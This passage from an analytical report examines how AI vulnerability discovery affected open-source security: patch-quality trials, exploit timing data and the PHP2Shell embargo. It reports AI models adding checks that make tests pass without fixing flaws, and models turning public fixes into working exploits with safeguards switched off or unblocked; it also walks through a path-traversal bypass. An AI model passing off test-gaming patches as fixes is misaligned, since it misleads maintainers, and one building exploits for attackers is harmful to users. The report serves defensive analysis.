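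The obvious explanation is that the specialists moved to code where they faced less competition, but some of the 57% fall may have happened anyway. People who specialised in one kind of code in 2024 will tend to drift towards a more ordinary mix, whatever AI companies do. To reduce this effect, Mosk measured specialisation in 2024 and started the comparison in 2025, but the specialists' reports on Glasswing code were already declining during 2025.

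Nor did outsiders as a whole abandon the Glasswing firms, since total outside finds there tripled. Newcomers more than replaced the specialists who left.

### Attackers used a smaller share of the flaws

Before the launch, attackers had used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities by one month after publication. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The interval runs from almost no change to a fall of 1.8 points, which is larger than the original share. The main change was in zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers are already using at publication.

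The share of published vulnerabilities that attackers use can fall without any drop in attacks. If the firms publish 380 vulnerabilities a month and attackers use 6.5 of them, the share is 1.7%. If the firms publish 830 and attackers still use 6.5, the share falls to 0.8%. This seems to be what happened, since attackers used about 6.5 of each month's vulnerabilities from the Glasswing firms within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

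Mosk compared counts of exploited vulnerabilities for the Glasswing firms with those for the 26 large firms, because attacks on Chinese products usually come to light much later. The estimated change in the number exploited within three months ranges from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. Mosk concludes that this rules out a doubling of attacks, but a doubling remains possible on two other measures. The interval extends to 2.6 times as many for vulnerabilities exploited within one month, and to almost three times as many for attacks that began only after disclosure, which are the ones that publication could have helped.

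There is no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws, though the evidence that they didn't is weak. The findings also don't show that Mythos Preview prevented attacks by finding flaws first, because the number of zero-days hadn't fallen. Mosk expects any such effect to take longer to appear, since before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in 2026.

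### What this means for volunteer projects

Nearly all the Glasswing firms can pay people to fix their own products. The exception is the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects whose maintainers work for many different companies or for none. Its disclosures didn't rise after it gained access. They averaged 15.8 a month in the six months before access, 13 in April and May, and 9.5 from June to September. Excluding the Linux Foundation raises the estimated effect from about 120% to 140%.

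One organisation's monthly counts are weak evidence, and these exclude most of the open-source code people associate with the foundation. They total about 300 vulnerabilities since 2024, far too few to include the Linux kernel, which had well over ten thousand. Still, access to the model may do little to increase disclosures when the organisation that receives it doesn't employ the people who write the fixes.

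Mosk's method also leaves out work that the Glasswing firms created for others. It assigns each vulnerability to the owner of the affected product, so a flaw that Google finds in a volunteer's library doesn't count as Google's. The firms could use Mythos Preview on open-source code, and Cloudflare did so for projects it depends on. The finding that fixes kept pace is therefore weak evidence about the volunteers who received reports from these firms.

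The researchers who moved to other code could add to this load, but the study doesn't show whether volunteers received any of the displaced reports. Mosk groups open-source projects with Samsung, Siemens and thousands of other companies as "other non-Chinese" vendors, and gives no separate estimate for open source. Mosk also describes the researchers' new targets as code that the model "had not reached". That description doesn't really fit open source, because Anthropic's own scans had already covered many projects.

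The shift was probably small in any case. Mosk's sample has 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on Glasswing firms' code. Before the launch, each reported an average of 0.02 vulnerabilities a month in other non-Chinese code. Multiplying that rate by about two and a half adds fewer than 30 vulnerabilities a month for the whole group, though researchers who had split their time would add some more. If about 15% of reports were confirmed, as at cURL, 30 vulnerabilities would mean about 200 reports, many of them to companies. By comparison, Anthropic alone sent open-source projects about 650 reports a month between May and November.

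## Trials of AI-written patches: whether AI can write the fixes

Volunteer projects can't assign extra engineers to repairs as the Glasswing firms did, but many could use an AI model to write fixes. How much this would help depends on how often the patches are correct and how long maintainers take to check them.

### What a correct patch has to do

A security patch has to remove the cause of the flaw, leave everything else working, and block variations of the attack. A patch can pass all of a project's tests without fixing the flaw, because most tests check that the program does what its users want.

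Suppose a website keeps shared documents in one folder and opens whichever file a visitor names. In a file path, "../" means "go up one folder", so a visitor who asks for "../passwords.txt" gets a file from outside the shared folder. Someone reports this, and an AI model writes a patch that deletes "../" from every request. The site's tests still pass, and the reported attack no longer works.

The patch deletes "../" from the requested file name, so an attacker can ask for "....//passwords.txt", which becomes "../passwords.txt" when the "../" in the middle is removed. The website may also have a preview page that opens files through separate code, which the patch didn't change. A stricter patch could reject every name with two dots in a row, but that would also block harmless files such as "minutes..final.txt". A correct patch checks where the requested file actually is, blocks anything outside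 the shared folder, and applies the same check to the preview page too.

Some test suites check for such mistakes. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), a set of real flaws in C and C++ programs, adds fuzzing and compares how programs behave after different fixes.

People also write incomplete patches. In a 2017 analysis of 4,080 security fixes, cited by Lbath and colleagues, about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. That rate is a more sensible standard for AI than perfection, but it covers fixes that projects had accepted, while most trials of AI count every patch a model produces.

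### The 1Password trial

In a summer 2026 study for 1Password, which makes a password manager, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested whether two leading models could repair six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software. They called the typical result "F.L.A.W.E.D.", short for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects".

Two of the six flaws were Copy Fail, in the Linux kernel, and a memory error in Chrome. The other four let an attacker run code through the Exim mail server, the ActiveMQ messaging system, the Spring AI programming framework or Google's Gemini CLI. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted flaws so severe that people would hurry to fix them, and less than two months old, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each complete fix also required changes in several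 places. The trial is therefore a good test of new and difficult repairs, but a poor guide to how well AI would fix the average flaw.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser restrictions that vetted security users get. Each model tried to fix each flaw 540 times, with 20 attempts for every combination of three setups and nine prompts. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. The team left out 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

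| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and broke nothing | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Removed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

(The figures in the last three rows come from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.)

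The team had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. The failures resembled those in the website example. According to the paper, as quoted by CyberScoop, the models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code paths, or added checks that made the tests pass without removing the cause. Some patches in the second row blocked valid input as well as malicious input.

More than a third of the patches that removed a flaw were also fragile. In Spring AI, for example, text from a user could reach a component that evaluates it as a command. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, which stopped the known attack but left the dangerous component in place. A correct fix would have replaced that component with a restricted version. Only 17% of all patches were robust fixes, according to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*.

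The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models received only correct information and fell to 15% when they received wrong information. A model that starts from a bad report will therefore probably write a bad patch, so maintainers still have to triage a report before asking a model to fix the bug.

### How far to trust the 26%

The two AI models that wrote the patches also graded them. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* is a polemic against the August version of the paper, but it draws useful details from it. The AI grades agreed with the team's human review in only 65.9% of cases. In another benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time.

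One of the reference answers was also wrong. For Copy Fail, the graders used the kernel developers' first fix, which contained an off-by-one error (a count too high or too low by one) that the developers corrected in the next change. Of the 783 AI patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in 24 of those. For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches that took the right approach only moved the memory error to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

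Both problems make the models look better than they were, so the true share of clean fixes could be below 26%. But graders that disagree with people a third of the time may also have rejected good patches. Nobody has published a corrected total. flyingpenguin also quotes a 65% success rate with correct information, more than double the 31% in 1Password's summary. The two figures may cover different sets of prompts, but they leave it unclear how much correct information helps.

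The trial had no human comparison group. One would have been useful, because the kernel's own developers made the same off-by-one error in their first attempt to fix Copy Fail.

1Password revised the paper in the autumn, narrowing its title from patches by frontier models in general to patches for "complex, novel vulnerabilities". It also acknowledged that its cost limits and default settings may have made the models perform worse. Trail of Bits went further and wrote that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching", though the firm has an interest in defending AI patching because it writes AI-assisted patches for OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme.

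The trial is good evidence that a plausible AI patch for a complicated flaw is often wrong, and weak evidence for any exact percentage.

### Why benchmarks give higher rates

Other tests have produced much better results. PatchEval is a benchmark built from real, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues report that on one version, PatchEval-Verified, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of the vulnerabilities, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the best combinations of model and tools correctly fixed about 45 of 63 vulnerabilities, or 71%, and the weakest about 36.

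PatchEval-Verified and the 1Password trial both tested GPT-5.5, so differences between models can't explain most of the gap. The choice of flaws probably explains much of it. Team Atlanta chose its 63 flaws to cover many kinds of project and vulnerability, and did not try to collect difficult ones. 1Password used only flaws whose fixes required changes in several places. Older flaws are also easier, because the published fix may be in a model's training data.

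*EviRepair* (2026) tested several repair systems on PatchEval and found that they did about equally well on SQL injection, where the fix follows a familiar pattern. Its own system adds a step that works out what the program should allow before writing any code. This step helped most with authorisation flaws, which let people do things they shouldn't be allowed to do. It also helped when the fix belonged far from where the flaw appeared.

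The tests also define success differently. The success rate in 1Password's test was 26%, but it would have been 46% if the test had ignored unwanted changes in behaviour. It would have been higher still if the test had counted every patch that stopped the reported attack, as many benchmarks do.

Automated tests can be too strict as well. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026) found that five security tests rejected valid fixes for differing from the expected ones. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points.

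A maintainer may not want a patch even if it passes good tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and rejected many that an automatic grader would have accepted. These changes fixed ordinary bugs, so the result may not apply to security fixes. The same maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, so a merge rate of 70% might be about as good as people achieve.

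Maintainers should probably expect results closer to the benchmark rates for a routine flaw in one place, and worse results, like 1Password's, for a new flaw that spans several files.

### Patches that real projects accepted

Figures from real projects avoid the artificial setting, but somebody has usually discarded the worst patches before the counting starts.

By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes that open-source projects accepted, according to Lbath and colleagues. Google counted the fixes itself, and the agent passed on only patches that its own checks found to fix the cause of the flaw without adding new errors. These fixes show that AI could write patches that maintainers would accept half a year before Mythos Preview. The success rate can't be calculated from them without the number of attempts.

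SecurityWeek reported in June that human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes by OpenAI's Codex Security tool since March, across more than 30,000 code repositories. This figure also doesn't show how many fixes the reviewers rejected.

Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* reports that Patch the Planet had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472, or just under 70%, and the other 207 were still open. Lbath and colleagues give the merge rate as 69%. An earlier tally, in Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, had 466 merged and 213 open, which also adds up to 679. Neither tally includes a figure for rejected patches, so either maintainers had rejected none or the total leaves them out.

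The 69% also depended on a good deal of human work. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a Trail of Bits engineer spends a full week on each project, and security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. A maintainer who runs a model alone should expect a lower rate. The programme had also written patches for only a third of its 2,055 findings, and if the engineers began with the simplest ones, the rate may be lower for the rest.

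In the programme's first week, maintainers merged 37 of 64 proposed changes, but not all 37 were repairs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) notes that they included new tests, scanning tools and features that maintainers had long wanted.

The most impressive rate comes from OpenAI's work on its own systems. *The defender's window is closing* describes the company's "Defense Factory", which continuously finds and repairs flaws. AI agents wrote all the patches, tested them against running services and passed them to human reviewers. OpenAI later rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes, but it doesn't give the total, so the rate could be based on a few hundred fixes or many thousands.

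A low rollback rate mainly shows that the patches didn't break anything. Nobody would have rolled back the first patch in the website example, because the site would have kept working for its visitors. OpenAI has a step for retesting fixes after release, which might catch such a patch, but an incomplete fix would count towards the 0.53% only if somebody then withdrew it. Lbath and colleagues treat the 0.53% as evidence that AI patches can be as reliable as an expert's. That seems generous, since the 7% figure for human fixes counts incomplete fixes rather than rollbacks.

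OpenAI also had advantages that few volunteer projects have. It mobilised more than 250 people for the effort, owned the code and built test environments where the agents could reproduce each flaw.

### Traces of AI in published advisories

*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, looked for AI patches across open source. The researchers started with the 35,774 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. They searched the affected projects' histories for changes with signs of AI coding tools, such as a credit in the change's description, and kept those that an advisory cited.

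They found such signs for 469 advisories in 189 projects. In 448 cases, the sign was an AI tool's name in the change itself, most often Claude. In the other 21, the project only contained instructions or settings for an AI tool. They removed another 29 advisories because a person's name had been mistaken for a tool's.

The 469 advisories are 1.3% of all the reviewed advisories. Most of them date from 2026, when GitHub published 10,492 reviewed advisories, so the share for that year is at most 4.5%. The true share is probably much higher, because developers don't have to credit a tool, and about one contributor in five in the Linux Foundation's survey never mentioned using AI.

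Maintainers weren't using AI only for trivial repairs. Of the 469 advisories, 200 concerned flaws of high severity and 49 critical ones.

Segal and colleagues show that AI-assisted patches are already part of normal security work in open source, but they didn't test whether the patches worked. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review the AI-linked advisories and 19 days to review others from the same months. That difference could easily be due to chance, and review time doesn't measure how long maintainers needed for the fix. The study also leaves out AI patches that maintainers rejected, because it starts from published advisories.

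### How much work a patch saves

Stenberg found that triage takes most of the time at cURL and that the fix is usually quick. A ready-made patch doesn't remove the triage, and it adds something else to review.

Even when most AI patches are good, they may save a maintainer little time. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to write a fix and one hour to review somebody else's. If 80% of AI patches are good, the maintainer spends an hour reviewing each one and two more hours writing a fix for each of the 20% that fail. That averages 1.4 hours per fix, a saving of 36 minutes. If only 26% are good, the average is about 2.5 hours, and the maintainer would do better to ignore the patches.

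An AI patch saves time only if its chance of being right is greater than the time a maintainer needs to review it divided by the time they would need to write the fix themselves. For a hard flaw that takes twelve hours to fix and three to review, a 26% success rate roughly breaks even. This calculation assumes that the maintainer always notices a bad patch. If a bad patch gets through, users wrongly believe they are safe, and somebody has to do the work again.

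Generating patches costs little compared with finding out which ones are clean. An attempt in the 1Password trial cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic checks. At the average success rate of about one in four, each clean patch cost between $8 and $11, which would pay a security expert for only a few minutes. Anthropic told 1Password that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running them instead of only reading them, with experts as the final reviewers.

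AI patches also tend to be most reliable for routine flaws, which maintainers could have fixed quickly anyway. Fixing harder flaws requires knowing what the program is supposed to allow, and triage is slow because it requires the same knowledge. One maintainer in Patch the Planet told Trail of Bits that other AI-generated reports are usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model". A patch based on the wrong security model will probably be wrong too.

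Maintainers save more work when the sender has also done the checking. The same maintainer said that Patch the Planet's own findings were all correct, with realistic severity ratings and patches that needed only minor changes. Trail of Bits chose these comments for its own website, but they fit the argument that curated reports make less work for maintainers. Here the maintainers were spared triage as well as coding, largely because engineers had spent a week learning about the project.

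Backporting may be the best use of AI patches for a maintainer working without such help. The maintainer already has a correct fix for the newest version, so the model only has to adapt it to older code. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers merged every backport submitted by the AI agent PortGPT. Trail of Bits says that OpenAI's Codex cuts the work on each fix from days to hours, though people still review the result. Stenberg spent a week in August backporting 93 fixes to older releases, so AI help with backporting could save him more time than help with the original patches.

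Writing fixes can also take longer at projects other than cURL, whose maintainers have known the code for decades. In April, Kubernetes had begun to get stuck on writing and releasing fixes after getting through more of its triage. A project in that position has more to gain from AI patches if it still has someone who can judge them.

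## Demonstrations and attack data: whether attackers profit from the delay

Attackers can profit from a delay in two ways. They may find a flaw independently while the report is still waiting in a maintainer's queue. Or, after the maintainers publish a fix, attackers may read it to learn where the flaw was and then attack people who haven't updated.

The April warning was mainly about flaws that stay unfixed. Faster repair makes attackers less likely to find those flaws first, but they can still read the fixes. When cURL publishes 24 vulnerabilities with one release, attackers learn about all of them while most people are still running the vulnerable version.

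### Exploits built from public fixes

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn published fixes into attacks. The test used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. The models had no internet access. For each fix, they received the software from before and after the change and basic facts such as the severity rating.

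A model first had to crash the program by triggering the flaw. It then had to build a working exploit that ran the attacker's code in Firefox or took full control of a Windows machine.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Crashes, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Crashes, Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

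Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla typically released these fixes to users 19 days after they appeared in its public code, so an attacker with the model would have had more than two weeks to use the exploits. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

Human attackers used to take much longer. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. This comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because some of those attackers may have started late.

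The tests also left out much of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's protections. The Windows exploits required an ordinary account on the machine. Anthropic had chosen the fixes, whereas an attacker has to pick out the security fixes from many routine changes. An attacker also has to find victims and avoid detection. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that would normally block such requests.

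Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category. This matters for people who decide which updates to install first, because ratings based on what human experts find difficult may be a poor guide to what a model can do.

### The same test with a model anyone can download

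Few attackers could have used Mythos Preview in June, because Anthropic restricted access to it. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described a similar test by Epoch AI of GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model released in August. The test targeted the whole browser and used only information that was public when Mozilla released each version.

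GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies that provided access to the model blocked it.

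The method is less dependable than six out of six suggests. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in its 27 October release, after Epoch AI reported it. Because several attacks relied on the same extra flaw, they weren't independent tests, and the success rate against later versions could be much lower.

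The $1,000 also leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on all its Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome without producing a working attack, though Ament and colleagues thought a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, faster than before but still slower than the attacks in the experiment. Most open-source projects leave a longer gap between publishing a fix in their code and releasing it to users. A fix for a minor cURL flaw can sit in the public code for weeks before the next release, although attackers have less use for minor flaws.

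### How quickly real attacks follow

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that were added to it within 90 days of their CVE records being published. The median time from publication to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

Working exploit code took longer to become public in 2026, appearing a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

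This is decent evidence that attacks did not speed up in the first half of 2026. But the last records in the analysis date from mid-July, before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The median was also already so short that it could not have fallen much, especially since CISA needs time to confirm an attack before listing it.

Individual attacks can be much faster. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo, another open-source tool, in less than ten hours. These cases are alarming, but they are compatible with a stable median of a few days, because half of the exploited flaws are attacked sooner than the median.

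Each year, CISA listed between 24% and 30% of its entries on or before the day of the CVE record, with no trend. Somebody was already exploiting those flaws when the public learned of them, so this share is the most relevant figure for flaws that attackers find independently.

That doesn't rule out an increase in secret attacks. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which attacks on undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. If that average is still roughly right, many attacks that began in the summer of 2026 won't become known until 2027.

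The backlog leaves many flaws for attackers to find. In November, Anthropic had 4,458 reports without a recorded fix. An older estimate for privately held flaws put rediscovery at 5.7% a year, and at that rate other people would find about 250 of these within a year. Duplicate reports to Linux suggest that rediscovery is now several times more common, in which case the number could exceed a thousand. However, many of the 4,458 are minor, and not everyone who finds a flaw is an attacker.

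### A constant share of a growing total

Attackers could also exploit more flaws without exploiting any of them sooner. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of vulnerabilities in 2026. The total number of vulnerabilities had more than doubled, so the number exploited rose too.

Issuers published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. If attackers used 1.4% of these flaws in both periods, the number used would have risen from about 555 to about 1,256, an increase of around 700.

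This is an illustration, not a count of attacks. Attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws, so the final share for 2026 may be higher. Security companies may have become better at noticing attacks. At the Glasswing firms, the share fell while the number of exploited flaws stayed about the same, so any increase probably came from other software.

The number of attacked flaws also doesn't measure the harm. A single flaw in widely used software can have more victims than hundreds of flaws in obscure programs. But if twice as many flaws are attacked, the people who install updates have twice as many to patch urgently.

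### Why one measure is negative

Mandiant's figures seem inconsistent with the stable median. Lbath and colleagues report that Mandiant's mean time from a patch to the first observed attack was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The 2025 estimate means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch.

| Measure | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
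| CISA's catalogue | CVE record | Listing as exploited | Median of 2 to 5 days each year, 2022–2026 |
| Public exploit code | CVE record | Publication of the code | Median of 1 to 2 days in 2020–2025, 5 days in 2026 |
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | – | – | About 1.4% of vulnerabilities exploited |

Much of the conflict comes from comparing a mean with a median. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year. They start using six of them 3 days after the patch and two of them 16 days after it. They found the other two themselves and had been using them for 60 days when the patch came out. The median start is 3 days after the patch, but the mean is 7 days before it.

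If attackers had been using those last two flaws for only 20 days, the mean would be +1 day and the median would still be 3. So Mandiant's mean can fall by more than a week without attackers exploiting published fixes any faster. It could drop because attackers find more flaws before the patch or use them for longer before anyone notices.

CISA's catalogue hardly registers those early weeks, because it records when the agency listed a flaw and not when the attacks started.

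Mandiant's series also ends in 2025, so it can't show any effect of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.4-Cyber. Most of the fall came before 2024, when AI models were not yet finding vulnerabilities in real software, so attackers were evidently getting quicker without them.

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of any clear change in 2026. Defenders may have coped with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, at least in ways the catalogues record. They found confirmed attacks involving AI agents, but no source that attributed a measurable share of break-ins to such attacks. The demonstrations suggest that attackers could soon become faster, but the records so far don't show that they have.

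### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs on web servers, and sites built with WordPress, Drupal or Joomla depend on it. In October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes how the secrecy around them broke down.

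| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif reports the first bug, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz sends its own report |
| 18 September | OpenAI independently reports the same underlying flaw, with more ways to attack it |
| 17 October | First attack attempts |
| 20 October | The CVE identifiers leak, PHP's team brings the release forward by a day, and Calif posts a demonstration video by mistake |
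| 21 October | Chainguard publishes fixed software early, and PHP's team releases the patches |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to three days before the leak, so the leak can't explain them. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves or got a hint from someone who knew about it.

People disagreed about whether the reported early attacks were real. Chainguard, which distributes software in ready-to-run packages, had received the patch under embargo and published it more than six hours before the planned time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attackers were already using exploits. According to Moussouris, the PHP Foundation objected that Chainguard had broken the embargo on its own, and the foundation's team knew of no working public exploit. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, also found the reports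 of exploits unconvincing.

But several security companies had seen exploitation attempts before the release, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). This is compatible with the foundation's statement, because an attempt can fail and an attacker with a working exploit has no reason to publish it. On the evening of the release, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) concluded that the available reports didn't establish how many attacks had succeeded.

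PHP's small team of maintainers had also known about the bug for much longer than the embargo lasted, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). This is close to the danger described in the April essay, that a small team would leave a serious flaw open until attackers found it. But the neglect began around 2024, so a flood of AI reports in 2026 can't have caused it. The new reports may even have helped, since PHP had a fix 71 days after the first of them.

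In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another PHP flaw that reopened the attack route the earlier fix had closed.

### Whether embargoes are losing their value

The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argued that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes embargoes less effective. He says projects have to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). The security researcher Himanshu Anand made a similar case against the 90-day window, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

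The PHP case supports much of this. Lorenc said that one of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and that Chainguard's team found the same bugs that night with a leading AI model. He was defending his early release at the time, so he had a reason to play down the value of keeping the bugs secret. His claim is still plausible, because if a model can build an exploit from a fix within hours, a hint about where to look should also save it a lot of searching.

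Embargoes also become harder to keep as more people find the same flaw because, as Moussouris points out, each finder is another party that has to stay silent. If every party had a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 14% with three parties and 64% with twenty. PHP's embargo included three finders, PHP's own team and the distributors who were preparing updates.

Yet the secrecy had some benefit. For 67 days after the first report, nobody observed an attack, and PHP's team used that time to prepare fixes for all four supported versions. Arghire reports that mass activity did not begin until shortly after the release, when everyone could read the patches. If Calif had published its report in August, that activity might have begun before a patch existed.

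So the argument is stronger against long embargoes than against embargoes in general. While maintainers are still writing a fix for a severe flaw, publication would help attackers more than users. Once the fix is ready, each further day of secrecy mainly gives distributors time to prepare, while the risk of a leak or an independent discovery grows. Secrecy protects users less when a flaw is minor and anyone can find it easily. The Linux rule on AI-found bugs is based on the same reasoning.

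Different finders may report the same flaw less often than the PHP case suggests. Three reports of one flaw in 38 days is a far higher rate than the old estimate of 5.7% a year, but two of the three came from OpenAI or its programme and may have relied on similar models. PHP is also an obvious target, and this embargo became famous because it failed. The old estimate could still be about right for a library that hardly anyone examines.

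A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists private development, continuous shipping and virtual patching among Madhavapeddy's proposals. Private development would hide a fix until its release, so attackers couldn't study it early. But outsiders couldn't test it either, and small projects depend on their help. Continuous shipping would release each fix as soon as it is ready, shortening the wait but giving users more updates to install. Virtual patching uses a filter in front of a website to block known attacks. It could have protected some PHP sites before they updated, but it is little help for flaws in laptop software.

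### Fixes that never reach a release

Sometimes maintainers fix a flaw in the newest code but forget to include the fix in the version people use. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls this a backport gap. It is worse for users than an ordinary wait for a release. Attackers can study the public fix, but users can't install it without building the software from the newest code.

In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi described an automated search for missing backports and said the results were "in the thousands". They included popular projects, and some of the flaws were serious.

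The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The change often named the security advisory, which made the gap easy for Nisimi to find and would make it just as easy for an attacker. The trouble was getting the fix into older versions. Only the maintainers know which of these they still support, so they have to decide which ones should get each fix. Some projects had no automatic process for this, while others had one they didn't use or that didn't work. Nisimi thought small teams tended to neglect this work because they focused on new features.

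"Thousands" is hard to interpret without the number of projects searched or the share of gaps that maintainers confirmed. Some of the gaps may be in old, unsupported versions. Orca sells security products, so it gains from drawing attention to the problem. But the mechanism is believable, and more vulnerability reports will probably make the problem worse, because each confirmed flaw adds another fix to carry over.

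Backport gaps also make repair statistics look too good, because a discovery programme may count a flaw as fixed once the patch is in the project's code, even if no release contains it.

### Slow installation

Even after a fix is released, many users take weeks or months to install it. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers were already using these flaws, so one would expect organisations to treat them as urgent.

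Automatic updates help, but they can still leave machines vulnerable for weeks. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines that Lbath and colleagues also cite, silent updates had fixed half of them after 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. The study dates from 2015, and browsers in particular now update faster, but 27 days is still much longer than the one or two days in which a model can build an exploit.

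Companies that manage their updates carefully also leave a gap between a patch's release and its installation. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating a company's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them, according to Xiao and colleagues. It forces a restart only on day 11. Some companies spread updates out like this on purpose, because a faulty update sent to every machine at once could disable them all.

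Web servers can be even further behind. Arghire noted that many were running outdated versions of PHP when the patches came out. PHP's maintainers had released fixes only for the four versions they still supported, so owners of older installations had to upgrade to a newer version first, which can break a website. Industrial control systems and medical devices often have to wait for a maintenance window or the manufacturer's update, even if a volunteer fixes the library within a day.

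## Interventions: what has been tried, and what has been measured

Projects, companies and governments have tried to cut the number of bad reports, give maintainers more help, and limit the damage from unfixed flaws. They have measured the effects of only some of these efforts.

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed measures. Evidence is strong if it shows a security benefit in everyday use, such as fewer vulnerabilities, and if a second organisation or several years of data confirm it. Any other measured result on real software counts as moderate. Evidence that comes only from a company that sells the measure or the AI model behind it counts as weak, as does everything else. The evidence is strong for one measure, moderate for six and weak for eight. Nobody has tested any of the measures against attackers who use AI, so the grades reflect only the evidence that a measure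 works in general.

### Ending and pausing bug bounties

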